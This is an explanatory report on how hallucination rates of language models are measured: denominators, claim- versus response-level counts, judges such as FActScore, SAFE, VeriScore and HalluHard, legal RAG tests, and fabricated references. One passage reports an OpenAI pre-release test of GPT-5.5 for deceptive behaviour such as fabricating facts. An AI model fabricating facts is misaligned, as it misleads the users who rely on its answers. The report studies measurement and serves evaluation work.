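# Measuring how often language models hallucinate when hallucinations are rare

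## What does a hallucination rate count?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from an enormous body of text to produce more text. Much of what it writes about the world is true, but it also produces what researchers call hallucinations, which are statements that it presents as fact but that no outside source supports. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by OpenAI, gives an example. A widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the post, confidently produced three different titles, all of them wrong.

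A hallucinated drug dose or court ruling can do far more harm than a hallucinated dissertation title, so developers and researchers want to know how often such serious errors happen and what causes them. Both questions are harder to answer when the errors are rare, because a researcher may have to check hundreds of correct statements to find a handful of false ones.

Two people can read the same answers, agree about every error, and still report hallucination rates that differ fourfold because they divided the number of errors by different totals.

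### Claims, measured rates and prevalence

The basic unit is the **claim**, a statement in a model's answer that a reader could check on its own. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" is a claim, but "I hope this helps" is not. A **hallucinated claim** is one that the model states as fact and that fails the study's external-support test, which is its rule for judging claims by evidence outside the model, such as a supplied document or a web search. This definition is slightly wider than OpenAI's, "plausible but false statements", because some tests also fail claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

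Suppose a researcher collects 400 answers that a model gave in ordinary use. They contain 2,000 claims, an average of five per answer, and 20 of those claims (1%) are hallucinated.

That 1% is a **measured rate**, the share of failures that a study reports. People usually want to know the **prevalence** (also called the base rate), which is the true share of failures in a stated population of outputs, such as every claim the model made to every user last month. The two numbers can differ even when everyone has worked carefully. The 400 answers might be unrepresentative of that population by chance, and the judge, meaning the person or model that applied the test, might have missed some bad claims or flagged some good ones.

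A hallucination rate needs a stated population. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the document published with the model to report its tests, gives an example of a prevalence estimate with its population stated, though for harassment rather than hallucination. It estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially break the company's harassment policy. OpenAI took anonymised conversations typical of recent traffic to the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new last turn, and counted violations before any other safety filter was applied. The company expects violations to be less common in what users see, which is a separate population with its own prevalence.

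The 2,000 in the example depends on how a person or program splits the answers into claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" could be one claim or two. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, points out that the denominator of the final score depends partly on how small a claim should be and which sentences are checkable. Results that rest on different splitting rules are therefore not interchangeable. If a second researcher splits each of the 1,980 sound claims in the example into two and leaves the 20 hallucinated ones whole, the same answers contain 20 hallucinated claims among 3,980, and the rate drops from 1% to 0.5%.

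### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

It also matters how the errors got into the sample. Belikova and Rykov sort test sets by what they call provenance.

**Natural output** is text that a model produces in its intended use, with no step added to provoke or insert errors. Researchers collect the text first and look for hallucinations afterwards.

**Semi-natural output** also contains genuine model errors, but researchers set up the conditions to make errors more likely. For the PsiloQA data set, they withheld the context a model would need to answer the question. For HaluEval-Wild, they selected real user queries that a model was likely to answer wrongly.

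**Synthetic errors** are errors that researchers create deliberately. For the test set FAVA-Bench, researchers inserted factual mistakes into text. For HaluEval (a different set from HaluEval-Wild), they generated hallucinated responses and then filtered them.

Only a model's natural output gives direct evidence of how often it hallucinates. If a researcher plants mistakes in half the passages of a test set, the 50% error rate reflects the researcher's choice. Such a set can still be useful for checking whether a detector finds planted mistakes, though Belikova and Rykov caution that success there doesn't necessarily carry over to the errors models make on their own.

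Semi-natural output is a more interesting case, because the errors are real and their rate does describe the model. It describes the model under one condition, though. Write *C* for that condition (say, a missing document) and *H* for a hallucinated claim. Then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *C*) · P(*C*) + P(*H* | not *C*) · P(not *C*)

The left-hand side is the prevalence. A provocation experiment supplies only P(*H* | *C*), the rate of hallucination when the document is missing. If that rate is 30%, 2% of claims in ordinary use arise with a document missing, and 0.41% of all other claims are hallucinations, then the prevalence is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.0041, which is 1%, the figure in the running example. If half of ordinary claims arose with a document missing, the same 30% rate would give a prevalence of about 15%. A researcher also needs to know how often the condition occurs in real use, and can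 only find that out by looking at real use.

Hallucination rates measured on prompts drawn from real conversations can also differ from the rate in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, reports rates on three sets of prompts: one representative of ChatGPT conversations heavy in factual content, one of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. All three have some connection to what people really ask, but OpenAI warns that the values "do not reflect production prevalence" because it chose the sets to show where the model is most likely to hallucinate. The flagged conversations seem to count as semi-natural under Belikova and Rykov's scheme, like HaluEval-Wild.

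### One set of answers, three denominators

The cleanest place to watch a denominator at work is a test with one claim per answer, where nobody has to split anything. SimpleQA is such a test. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how they built it from 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. A grading model marks every response correct, incorrect or not attempted. (The questions are hard by design: the people writing them kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong. So no SimpleQA score is a prevalence, whatever one divides by.)

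A model's hallucination rate depends on which questions are counted. OpenAI reports that out of every 100 SimpleQA questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained from 52, got 22 right and got 26 wrong. Dividing the wrong answers by all 100 questions gives a rate of 26%. One could also leave out the abstentions, since a model that declines to answer hasn't claimed anything, and divide by the 48 attempts, which gives 54%. Dividing by the 78 questions the model didn't answer correctly, including abstentions, gives 33%.

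The table shows the same calculations for OpenAI's o4-mini and for two older models that Wei and colleagues tested. The last two columns are computed from the first three.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
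| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3% | 5.1% | 19.6% | 79% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | 61% | 98% |

Dividing hallucinations by attempted answers instead of by all questions can widen the gap between two models or reverse their order. It barely changes the rate for o4-mini, which almost never abstained. Claude 3 Haiku abstained on three questions in four, so its rate per attempt is much higher than its rate per question. It hallucinated about a third as often as GPT-4o per question but more often per attempt, because four in five of the answers it gave were wrong.

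All three denominators are valid, but they measure different things. Dividing by all questions gives the chance that a question ends in a false answer. Dividing by attempts gives the chance that an attempted answer is false, which is useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one, instead of holding back or giving part of the answer.

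The trouble is that the one name covers more than one of these. The GPT-5 system card from OpenAI lists a SimpleQA "hallucination rate" of 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.75 for o4-mini, so there the denominator is all questions. A few paragraphs earlier in the same card, "hallucination rate" means the percentage of factual claims that contain an error. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses the phrase in yet another way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, present the company's test of 6,000 questions across 42 topics and define the rate as

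hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. Correct answers appear nowhere in it. This is the denominator in the table's last column, questions not answered correctly, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, keeps it.

The hallucination rate is the number of false answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. Jackson and colleagues report that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave false answers to 81% of the 61% of questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, gave false answers to about 22% of all the questions. A model that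 answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%. In the current edition, Artificial Analysis gives the lowest rate, 4%, to Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The two tests also differ in what they count in the numerator. For a question whose exact answer is 24.8, Jackson and colleagues class "25" as partially correct, so it counts in the denominator of their rate but not in the numerator. Wei and colleagues have no such grade, and they mark a response incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. A model that names the wrong footballer but adds that it isn't sure therefore gets the same mark as one that names him without hedging. The definition used here requires a claim stated as fact, so it is at least debatable whether the hedged answer is a hallucination.

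### From claims to whole answers

Ordinary answers contain several claims, so a hallucination rate can count either claims or whole answers, a choice that doesn't arise with SimpleQA. The **claim-level rate** is the share of claims that are hallucinated. The **response-level rate** is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated claim. Because one such claim is enough for the whole answer to count, the response-level rate is normally higher under the same standard of error.

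A simple formula connects them if errors fall independently. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is hallucinated and *k* the number of claims in an answer. Each claim is sound with probability 1 − *p*. All *k* are sound together with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one hallucination is whatever remains:

response-level rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In the running example, *p* is 0.01 and *k* is 5, so the formula gives 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. That is about 20 of the 400 answers, almost as many as there are bad claims. The rate is much higher for longer answers. At the same 1% per claim, a report with 50 claims has a 39% chance of containing at least one hallucination.

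There is good reason to doubt independence, because a model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and year of death all wrong. If the 20 hallucinated claims are in only 8 of the 400 answers, the response-level rate is 2%, while the claim-level rate is still 1%. With exactly five claims per answer, the response-level rate can range from 1%, if four answers are entirely false, to 5%, if each false claim is in a different answer. The formula's 4.9% is near the top of that range. When errors are rare, assuming independence gives nearly the highest possible response-level rate, and clustering can make the actual rate much lower.

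OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect. Its responses averaged 7.2 correct claims, or about 7.5 claims in all. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one, but the chart's response-level rate is 4.8%. Part of that gap may exist because errors cluster in the same responses. However, OpenAI included minor and major errors in the claim-level rate and only major ones in the response-level rate, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to clustering and how much to severity.

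When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2, it said that claim-level error rates are considerably lower than response-level ones because most answers contain many claims. That should hold when both rates use the same standard of error and the errors are spread over many answers. In the GPT-5 chart, where the standards differ and the errors may also cluster, the two rates are nearly equal, at 4.5% and 4.8%. The standard has also changed between documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, counts responses with at least one major factual error, while the August card for GPT-5.6 counts responses with any factual error. The response-level rates in those two cards would therefore measure different things even if the prompts were the same.

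A model can also improve more on one rate than on the other. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims are 23% more likely to be factually correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contain a factual error only 3% less often. The company says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

OpenAI's phrase "23% more likely to be correct" has two possible readings. Read literally, it would mean that GPT-5.4's claims were right at most 81% of the time, since nothing can be right more than 100% of the time. If OpenAI instead means that the share of incorrect claims, *p*, fell by 23%, we can roughly estimate how many more claims each response would need to contain. When *p* is small, the response-level rate is close to *k* times *p*, where *k* is the number of claims per response. For that rate to fall by 3% while *p* falls by 23%, *k* has to rise by a factor of 0.97/0.77,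 or about 1.26. Answers with about a quarter more claims would therefore cancel nearly all of the improvement. This calculation again assumes independence, so it indicates the size of the effect and doesn't estimate GPT-5.5's actual length.

Whether GPT-5.5 is 23% better or 3% better depends on how someone uses the answers. A person who takes one fact from a response gets roughly the claim-level gain. A person who forwards the whole response to a client gets the response-level gain, along with more information per answer. Adding trivially true claims also lowers the claim-level rate without removing any hallucinations. If each of the 400 answers in the running example had one more such claim, the rate would fall from 1% to 0.83% (20 out of 2,400), but the same answers would still contain hallucinations. Both GPT-5.5 figures come from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors,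 which OpenAI chose because they were prone to hallucination. The figures therefore compare two models on hard cases and don't show how common hallucinations are in ordinary use.

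## How does an external-support test classify a claim?

To report that 20 of 2,000 claims were hallucinated, a judge has to compare all 2,000 with evidence. Most current tests follow roughly the same procedure. The judge splits each answer into claims, restores the context each claim needs, drops claims that can't be checked, gathers evidence on the rest, gives each a verdict, and calculates a rate from the verdicts.

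Suppose a chatbot wrote this biography of a botanist (both are invented):

> Ada Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala in 1902. She joined the Lund herbarium in 1931 and later ran it for twenty years. Her field guide to mosses sold 40,000 copies. She guided younger scientists.

### From four sentences to a rate

The opening sentence makes four claims: that Lindqvist was Swedish, that she was a botanist, that she was born in Uppsala, and that she was born in 1902. If only the year is wrong, a judge who has to mark the whole sentence right or wrong must either reject three true claims or accept a false one. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The second sentence about Lindqvist adds two claims, the third adds two more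 (that she wrote a field guide to mosses, and that it sold 40,000 copies), and the last adds one, for a total of nine.

Next, each claim has to make sense on its own. A judge who sees only "She later ran it for twenty years" can't check it, so it becomes "Ada Lindqvist ran the Lund herbarium for twenty years". Early tests sometimes skipped this step. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a claim extracted with the phrase "his notable film credits" but without the person's name.

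Then the judge drops any claim that nobody could check. The claim that Lindqvist was a lighthouse can't be checked in any archive, so eight claims remain. How much this step removes depends on the kind of writing. When Song and colleagues had GPT-4 write different kinds of text, they found 2.31 checkable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in short stories.

The judge checks a claim against a body of evidence, such as a single encyclopedia entry, and classifies the claim as **supported**, **contradicted** or **undetermined** by that evidence.

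| Claim | Evidence in the entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist was Swedish | "Swedish botanist" | Supported |
| Lindqvist was a botanist | "Swedish botanist" | Supported |
| Lindqvist was born in Uppsala | Born in Uppsala | Supported |
| Lindqvist was born in 1902 | Born in 1904 | Contradicted |
| Lindqvist joined the Lund herbarium in 1931 | Joined in 1931 | Supported |
| Lindqvist ran the Lund herbarium for twenty years | Head from 1935 to 1955 | Supported |
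| Lindqvist wrote a field guide to mosses | Listed among her books | Supported |
| Lindqvist's field guide sold 40,000 copies | Nothing about sales | Undetermined |

The entry has only the two dates, so getting the twenty years requires subtracting one from the other. The test also needs a rule for claims with several parts. Song and colleagues call such a claim supported only if the evidence supports every part, and contradicted if the evidence contradicts even one part. They call it inconclusive, which this report calls undetermined, if some part has no evidence either way or if the sources disagree about that part.

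The last step is to calculate the rate, which depends on which claims are counted and how. Of the eight claims, one is contradicted, or 12.5%, and two lack support, or 25%. If the judge leaves out the undetermined claim, the rate is one in seven, or 14%. If the lighthouse claim had been kept, three of nine claims would have lacked support, or 33%.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An encyclopedia entry can be incomplete or wrong. Suppose a historian checks the entry against the original records. The birth register confirms the year 1904, and the publisher's accounts confirm the 40,000 copies. But the herbarium's payroll shows that Lindqvist retired in 1951, after sixteen years in charge, so the entry is wrong about that.

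The judge with the entry was testing **faithfulness**, which is whether a supplied or retrieved document supports a claim. The historian was testing **factuality**, which is whether a claim agrees with the state of the world at a given date. Belikova and Rykov include the date in their definition. The date matters because "The herbarium holds two million specimens" could be true when a model learns it and false by the time a user reads it.

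| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The entry supports it** | Lindqvist was born in Uppsala | Lindqvist ran the herbarium for twenty years |
| **The entry does not support it** | Lindqvist's field guide sold 40,000 copies | Lindqvist was born in 1902 |

Whether the top-right cell is a failure depends on what the user wanted. The claim repeats the entry's mistake, so it is accurate as a summary of the entry but gives a wrong fact to someone writing a history of the herbarium. In the bottom-left cell, the sales figure is correct but didn't come from the entry. A lawyer who told a chatbot to use only the attached contract would want to know about any claim that came from elsewhere, even a true one.

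Whether a claim counts as supported therefore depends on the evidence the judge consulted, and doesn't by itself establish whether the claim is true. In the biography, two of the eight claims are false and two are unsupported, so both rates happen to be 25%, but only the birth year is both false and unsupported.

Tests of factuality have the same limitation, because a judge can't compare a claim with the world directly. The judge instead compares it with a larger and more up-to-date set of documents, usually search results. This works well for checking what is true today, but less well for checking whether a model has departed from its training data. For that, *HalluLens* (2025) uses a fixed reference instead of live search.

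### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three tests from 2023 and 2024 established most of the procedure. They differ mainly in the evidence they use and in how they handle text that nobody can check.

FActScore, the earliest of the three, checks claims against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues argue that support should always be relative to a source that users trust, and they chose biographies because these contain specific facts that people seldom dispute. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split the answers into "atomic facts", starting from a draft by InstructGPT. A second group marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Where two annotators labelled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the system. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT's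 was 58%.

FActScore's closest equivalent to a step for dropping material was the "irrelevant" label, which annotators gave to facts unrelated to the question and facts that depended on an earlier unsupported one. According to the instructions, these facts should be removed from the biography without being checked, but the published percentages only add up if they stay in the denominator. This makes a big difference for PerplexityAI, a system with a search engine that often copied irrelevant search results into its answers. In the published count, 28.5% of its facts failed, but without the irrelevant ones, about 15% would have.

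Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage points of the score from human labels. But the scores can be this close even if the automatic version misclassifies many individual claims, as long as its errors cancel out.

Wikipedia has no page for much of what people ask about, so SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) uses Google instead. A model rewrites each claim to stand alone and checks whether the claim is relevant to the question. It then runs up to five searches, each time writing a query and reading the snippets Google returns, before it gives a verdict.

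Song and colleagues found that SAFE's extraction step produces too many claims. It split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". If the original sentence is correct, it counts four times in the model's favour. They also report that the relevance check removed some claims that a judge could have verified.

Replacing the search engine changes SAFE's verdicts a little. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a version that searches Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims correlated with the original's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. The paper treats the change as having very little effect, which is fair for a general factuality score, but the lower correlation for unsupported claims matters more when measuring a hallucination rate.

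Song and colleagues' VeriScore tries to extract only checkable claims. It looks for single events or states, with the times and places that identify them, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. The extracting model is also given the neighbouring sentences so it can fill in names. VeriScore then searches Google using each claim as the query, and the judge reads up to ten results.

Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons, but the setup somewhat favored VeriScore. To save time and money, Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove the kind of claim the raters disliked. The three annotators gave the same verdict on 82% of the 50 claims that all of them judged.

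Researchers still use FActScore and VeriScore. *OpenFActScore* (2025) presents an open-source version of FActScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### HalluHard

A search snippet is often too short to settle a technical claim. The supporting evidence may be in a footnote or a table, so a judge who reads only snippets may mark a true claim as unsupported. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that addresses this by opening the sources.

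HalluHard consists of 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by further questions from a model playing the user. The models under test must cite a source for every factual claim. One reason is that comparing an answer with Wikipedia can't show whether it departs from the training data, since a model may have learned the fact somewhere else. A citation at least gives the judge a specific source to look for.

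Outside programming, where the judge reads the whole response at once, HalluHard's procedure works like this:

1. A model extracts the claims, each with its citation.
2. A second component writes a search query and collects five candidate sources. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, searches again, up to five times. At each step it can pick out a few sources to read in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
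3. The program cuts the full texts into blocks and keeps the most relevant, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judging model answers two questions. Does the cited work exist, with the right details? And does it support what the claim attributes to it? If the judge can't decide, the claim goes to a model that can run its own web searches.

HalluHard counts a claim as hallucinated if it fails on either question. Even a true statement fails if its citation is invented, so HalluHard tests grounding rather than truth.

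Fan and colleagues show what the second question catches with a claim about SimpleQA, the set of short questions from the previous section. The claim correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but says that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A judge who only confirmed that the paper exists would have passed it. On the research questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking with web search failed on the reference for 6.4% of claims and on the content for 51.6%. (HalluHard's questions are deliberately hard, so these aren't everyday rates.)

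To check the judge, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours labelling just over 120 claims from ten answers. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts. HalluHard's judge matched their consensus on 87.9% of these verdicts and SAFE on 81.8%. On whether the reference was right, agreement with the consensus was 97.0% for HalluHard's judge and 94.0% for SAFE. Reading the full text seems to help, but the six-point gap on content is only about seven claims, and all the labelled claims came from one subject area.

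### How undetermined claims move the rate

In the biography only one claim was undetermined. In a real sample they can outnumber the contradicted ones many times over. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results, the people found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 undetermined. The hallucination rate in that sample could be any of three numbers:

- 45%, if undetermined claims count as hallucinated (144 of 320)
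- 2.8%, if they count as sound (9 of 320)
- 4.9%, if they don't count at all (9 of 185).

Song and colleagues merged contradicted and undetermined claims into a single "unsupported" category because there were so few contradictions. In their sample, 94% of the unsupported claims were undetermined. They write that it is hard to decide from search snippets whether an unsupported claim is hallucinated. For example, one claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. None of the search results mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, and the researchers found no evidence for or against the claim after a long search.

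There is still a good argument for counting such claims as failures. Documents rarely contradict a made-up obscure detail, because sources seldom say that an actress did *not* appear in a film. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found 13 that were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. Another 7 could only be inferred to be false, because Wikipedia should have mentioned them if they were true. One of these was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, though neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. A test that counted only explicit contradictions would miss errors like this.

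A claim's absence from the evidence is a stronger sign that it is false when the evidence is more complete. A film's full cast list is good evidence that an unlisted actress wasn't in it, but ten search snippets that don't mention a claim about tigers are poor evidence that the claim is false. Leaving out undetermined claims avoids having to interpret a missing mention, but the rate then covers only claims that were easy for the judge to settle, and the model may well be more likely to get those right.

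The choice matters just as much when failures are rare. Suppose that of the 20 hallucinated claims in the running example, the evidence contradicts 5 and leaves the other 15 undetermined. The rate is then 1% if the undetermined claims count and 0.25% if they don't, so a developer could report a rate four times lower without changing the model.

### Strict and lenient counts of legal answers

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) reports both kinds of count for the same legal question-answering systems. The eight systems it tested use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Each system combined one of four models, none newer than GPT-5, with either BM25, a search method that matches words, or E5, which matches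 meanings.

The 317 questions concerned two legal texts, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in English (149 questions) and Luxembourg's civil code in French (168). GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert reviewed them. A program then split each system's answers into claims and compared them with reference texts. Under the lenient rule, a claim counts as hallucinated if it is undetermined or contradicted. Under the strict rule, only contradicted claims count. ("Strict" refers to what qualifies as a hallucination, so the strict rate ought to be the lower one.)

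Each cell below gives the lenient rate, then the strict rate, in per cent. Claim rates are averages over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one.

| System | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 / 3.5 | 29.5 / 20.8 | 17.9 / 5.0 | 45.8 / 24.4 |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 3.4 / 3.3 | 20.1 / 20.8 | 16.4 / 6.6 | 41.1 / 27.9 |
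| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9 / 2.3 | 30.9 / 14.7 | 4.1 / 4.4 | 15.5 / 20.8 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5 / 0.9 | 20.1 / 10.7 | 1.2 / 6.1 | 8.3 / 16.6 |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 / 3.4 | 48.3 / 24.1 | 11.2 / 8.8 | 32.1 / 27.9 |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 4.7 / 2.6 | 21.5 / 10.7 | 4.7 / 6.8 | 13.7 / 20.2 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0 / 2.5 | 20.1 / 11.4 | 3.3 / 4.4 | 9.5 / 14.8 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6 / 1.5 | 36.2 / 5.3 | 4.9 / 6.3 | 22.0 / 20.8 |

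On the GDPR, the claim-level hallucination rate with E5 and GPT-5 falls, as expected, from 5.6% to 1.5% under the strict rule. Das and colleagues take this to mean that most of the hallucinated claims were unsupported rather than contradicted. Most of the answers that failed the lenient rule had only one hallucinated claim.

The civil code figures are odd because the strict claim-level rate is higher than the lenient rate for five of the eight systems, and about five times as high with BM25 and GPT-5. Every contradicted claim is also unsupported, so a strict count can't exceed a lenient count of the same claims against the same evidence.

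Das and colleagues don't explain this, but the two counts probably use different evidence. The lenient claim-level rates are identical to the "hallucination" scores in the paper that introduced the questions, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*. That paper counts a claim as hallucinated only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. If the reference answer contradicts a claim but a retrieved passage supports it, the claim is left out of the lenient count but could still be included in the strict one.

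The contradiction verdicts may also be unreliable. For the benchmark paper, a legal expert labelled 838 claims by comparing them with the retrieved passages, and RefChecker, the program that produces the benchmark's automatic verdicts, checked the same claims. The expert found 7 contradictions among the GDPR claims. RefChecker's reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 38 of those claims as contradictions, only one of them correctly. It did better on the civil code, where about 8 of its 33 flags were correct, but it still missed 16 of the 24 contradictions the expert found.

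The expert's labels don't have this inconsistency, because one person compared each claim with one set of passages. Of the 838 claims, 579 were supported, 228 undetermined and 31 contradicted. That gives a lenient rate of 31% and a strict rate of 3.7%.

The choice of rule can also change which model looks better. A second legal expert wrote 142 new questions, half on each text, and Das and colleagues ran six of the systems on them. With E5 as the search method, GPT-4 had a lower lenient rate than GPT-5 on the GDPR questions (1.9% of claims versus 5.9%) but a higher strict rate (9.6% versus 6.0%). The ranking also reversed on the civil code questions. GPT-5 may be less prone to contradict the evidence, as Das and colleagues conclude, but RefChecker's record on contradictions makes the strict comparison less reliable than the lenient one.

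## Which naturally produced claims does the test get wrong?

In the invented biography of Ada Lindqvist, the sales figure for her field guide was true but missing from the encyclopedia entry. Calling it unsupported is correct if the test measures faithfulness to the entry, but wrong if it measures factuality. A verdict is an error if a careful person would reverse it after applying the same rule to all the evidence the rule allows.

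The judge can err by flagging a sound claim as hallucinated (a **false positive**) or by passing a hallucinated claim (a **false negative**). The running example has 1,980 sound claims and 20 hallucinated ones, so the judge has 99 chances of a false positive for every chance of a false negative.

### Sound claims that the judge flags

Many false positives occur because evidence for the claim exists but the judge never sees it. The proof of Lindqvist's sales may be in a publisher's ledger that nobody has scanned. If the herbarium closed for repairs this morning, a judge searching pages collected last week won't find any mention of the closure. Or a user might paste in her grandmother's letters and ask for a summary, and the chatbot correctly reports that Lindqvist couldn't stand ferns. The letters are the only evidence for that, so a judge who sees only the answer will find no support for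 it.

A judge can miss evidence even when it is on the right page. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) built a test set of model answers to factual questions in four languages, each question paired with a Wikipedia page that contains the answer. A program gave the two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, only the three passages from the page that were most similar to the question, each about 120 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If a question asks where Lindqvist worked, and the answer correctly adds that she was born in Uppsala, those passages may not include the sentence about Uppsala.

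The judges then had to mark the claim correct or incorrect anyway, because Dentan and colleagues had dropped a neutral label that caused most of the disagreements between annotators. When the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they had to open other pages to settle some answers, typically unexpected ones that might still be right.

### Conversations without their personal details

OpenAI may have run into a version of the private-evidence problem with GPT-5.5. Before release, it tested the model for several categories of deceptive behaviour, including "fabricated facts", on prompts representative of ChatGPT use. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. But OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before studying them, and it suspects that this caused false positives in the category, possibly more for one model than for the other. It said it would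 investigate further.

The system card doesn't explain how removing details would do this, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a user writes, "I'm Ines Moreau and I run a bakery in Lyon. Write a short bio for my website." The chatbot's bio repeats her name and city. If the program blanks out both in the request but leaves one in the reply, the judge sees a detail that seems to have no source in the request.

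It could also happen another way. In these tests the new model writes its own final reply to an old conversation, so it may have to write a bio for someone whose name is already missing. If it makes up a name, that name really is invented, but the user with the bakery would never have received it. Either way, a model that tends to include more personal details in its replies would look more prone to fabrication.

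In the card, OpenAI also compares GPT-5.4 Thinking's original replies with new replies that the same model wrote to the same mix of conversations. The two sets had different rates of misbehaviour, so OpenAI concludes that its estimates are probably biased to a meaningful degree. The apparent rise in fabricated facts could be real, but this test is weak evidence for it.

### Fabricated references and the matching threshold

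References look like an easy case, since a paper either exists or it doesn't. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on topics in four academic fields and collected 69,557 references. A program searched for each one in three scholarly databases and scored the match out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each of the three ingredients ranges from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both.

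In the main results, a reference counted as real only if it scored at least 80. By that standard, the share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Naser lowered the threshold to 65, the range became 9.3% to 23.8%.

| Model | Fabricated, threshold 80 | Fabricated, threshold 65 | Rank at 80 | Rank at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% | 1 | 1 |
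| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% | 5 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% | 6 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% | 7 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.8% | 19.2% | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 10 | 9 |

Over all ten models, the fabricated share falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. In the paper's figures, GPT-5-nano also drops from second to fifth and Llama 4 Scout rises from ninth to sixth, although the text describes the top three and bottom two models as unaffected by the threshold.

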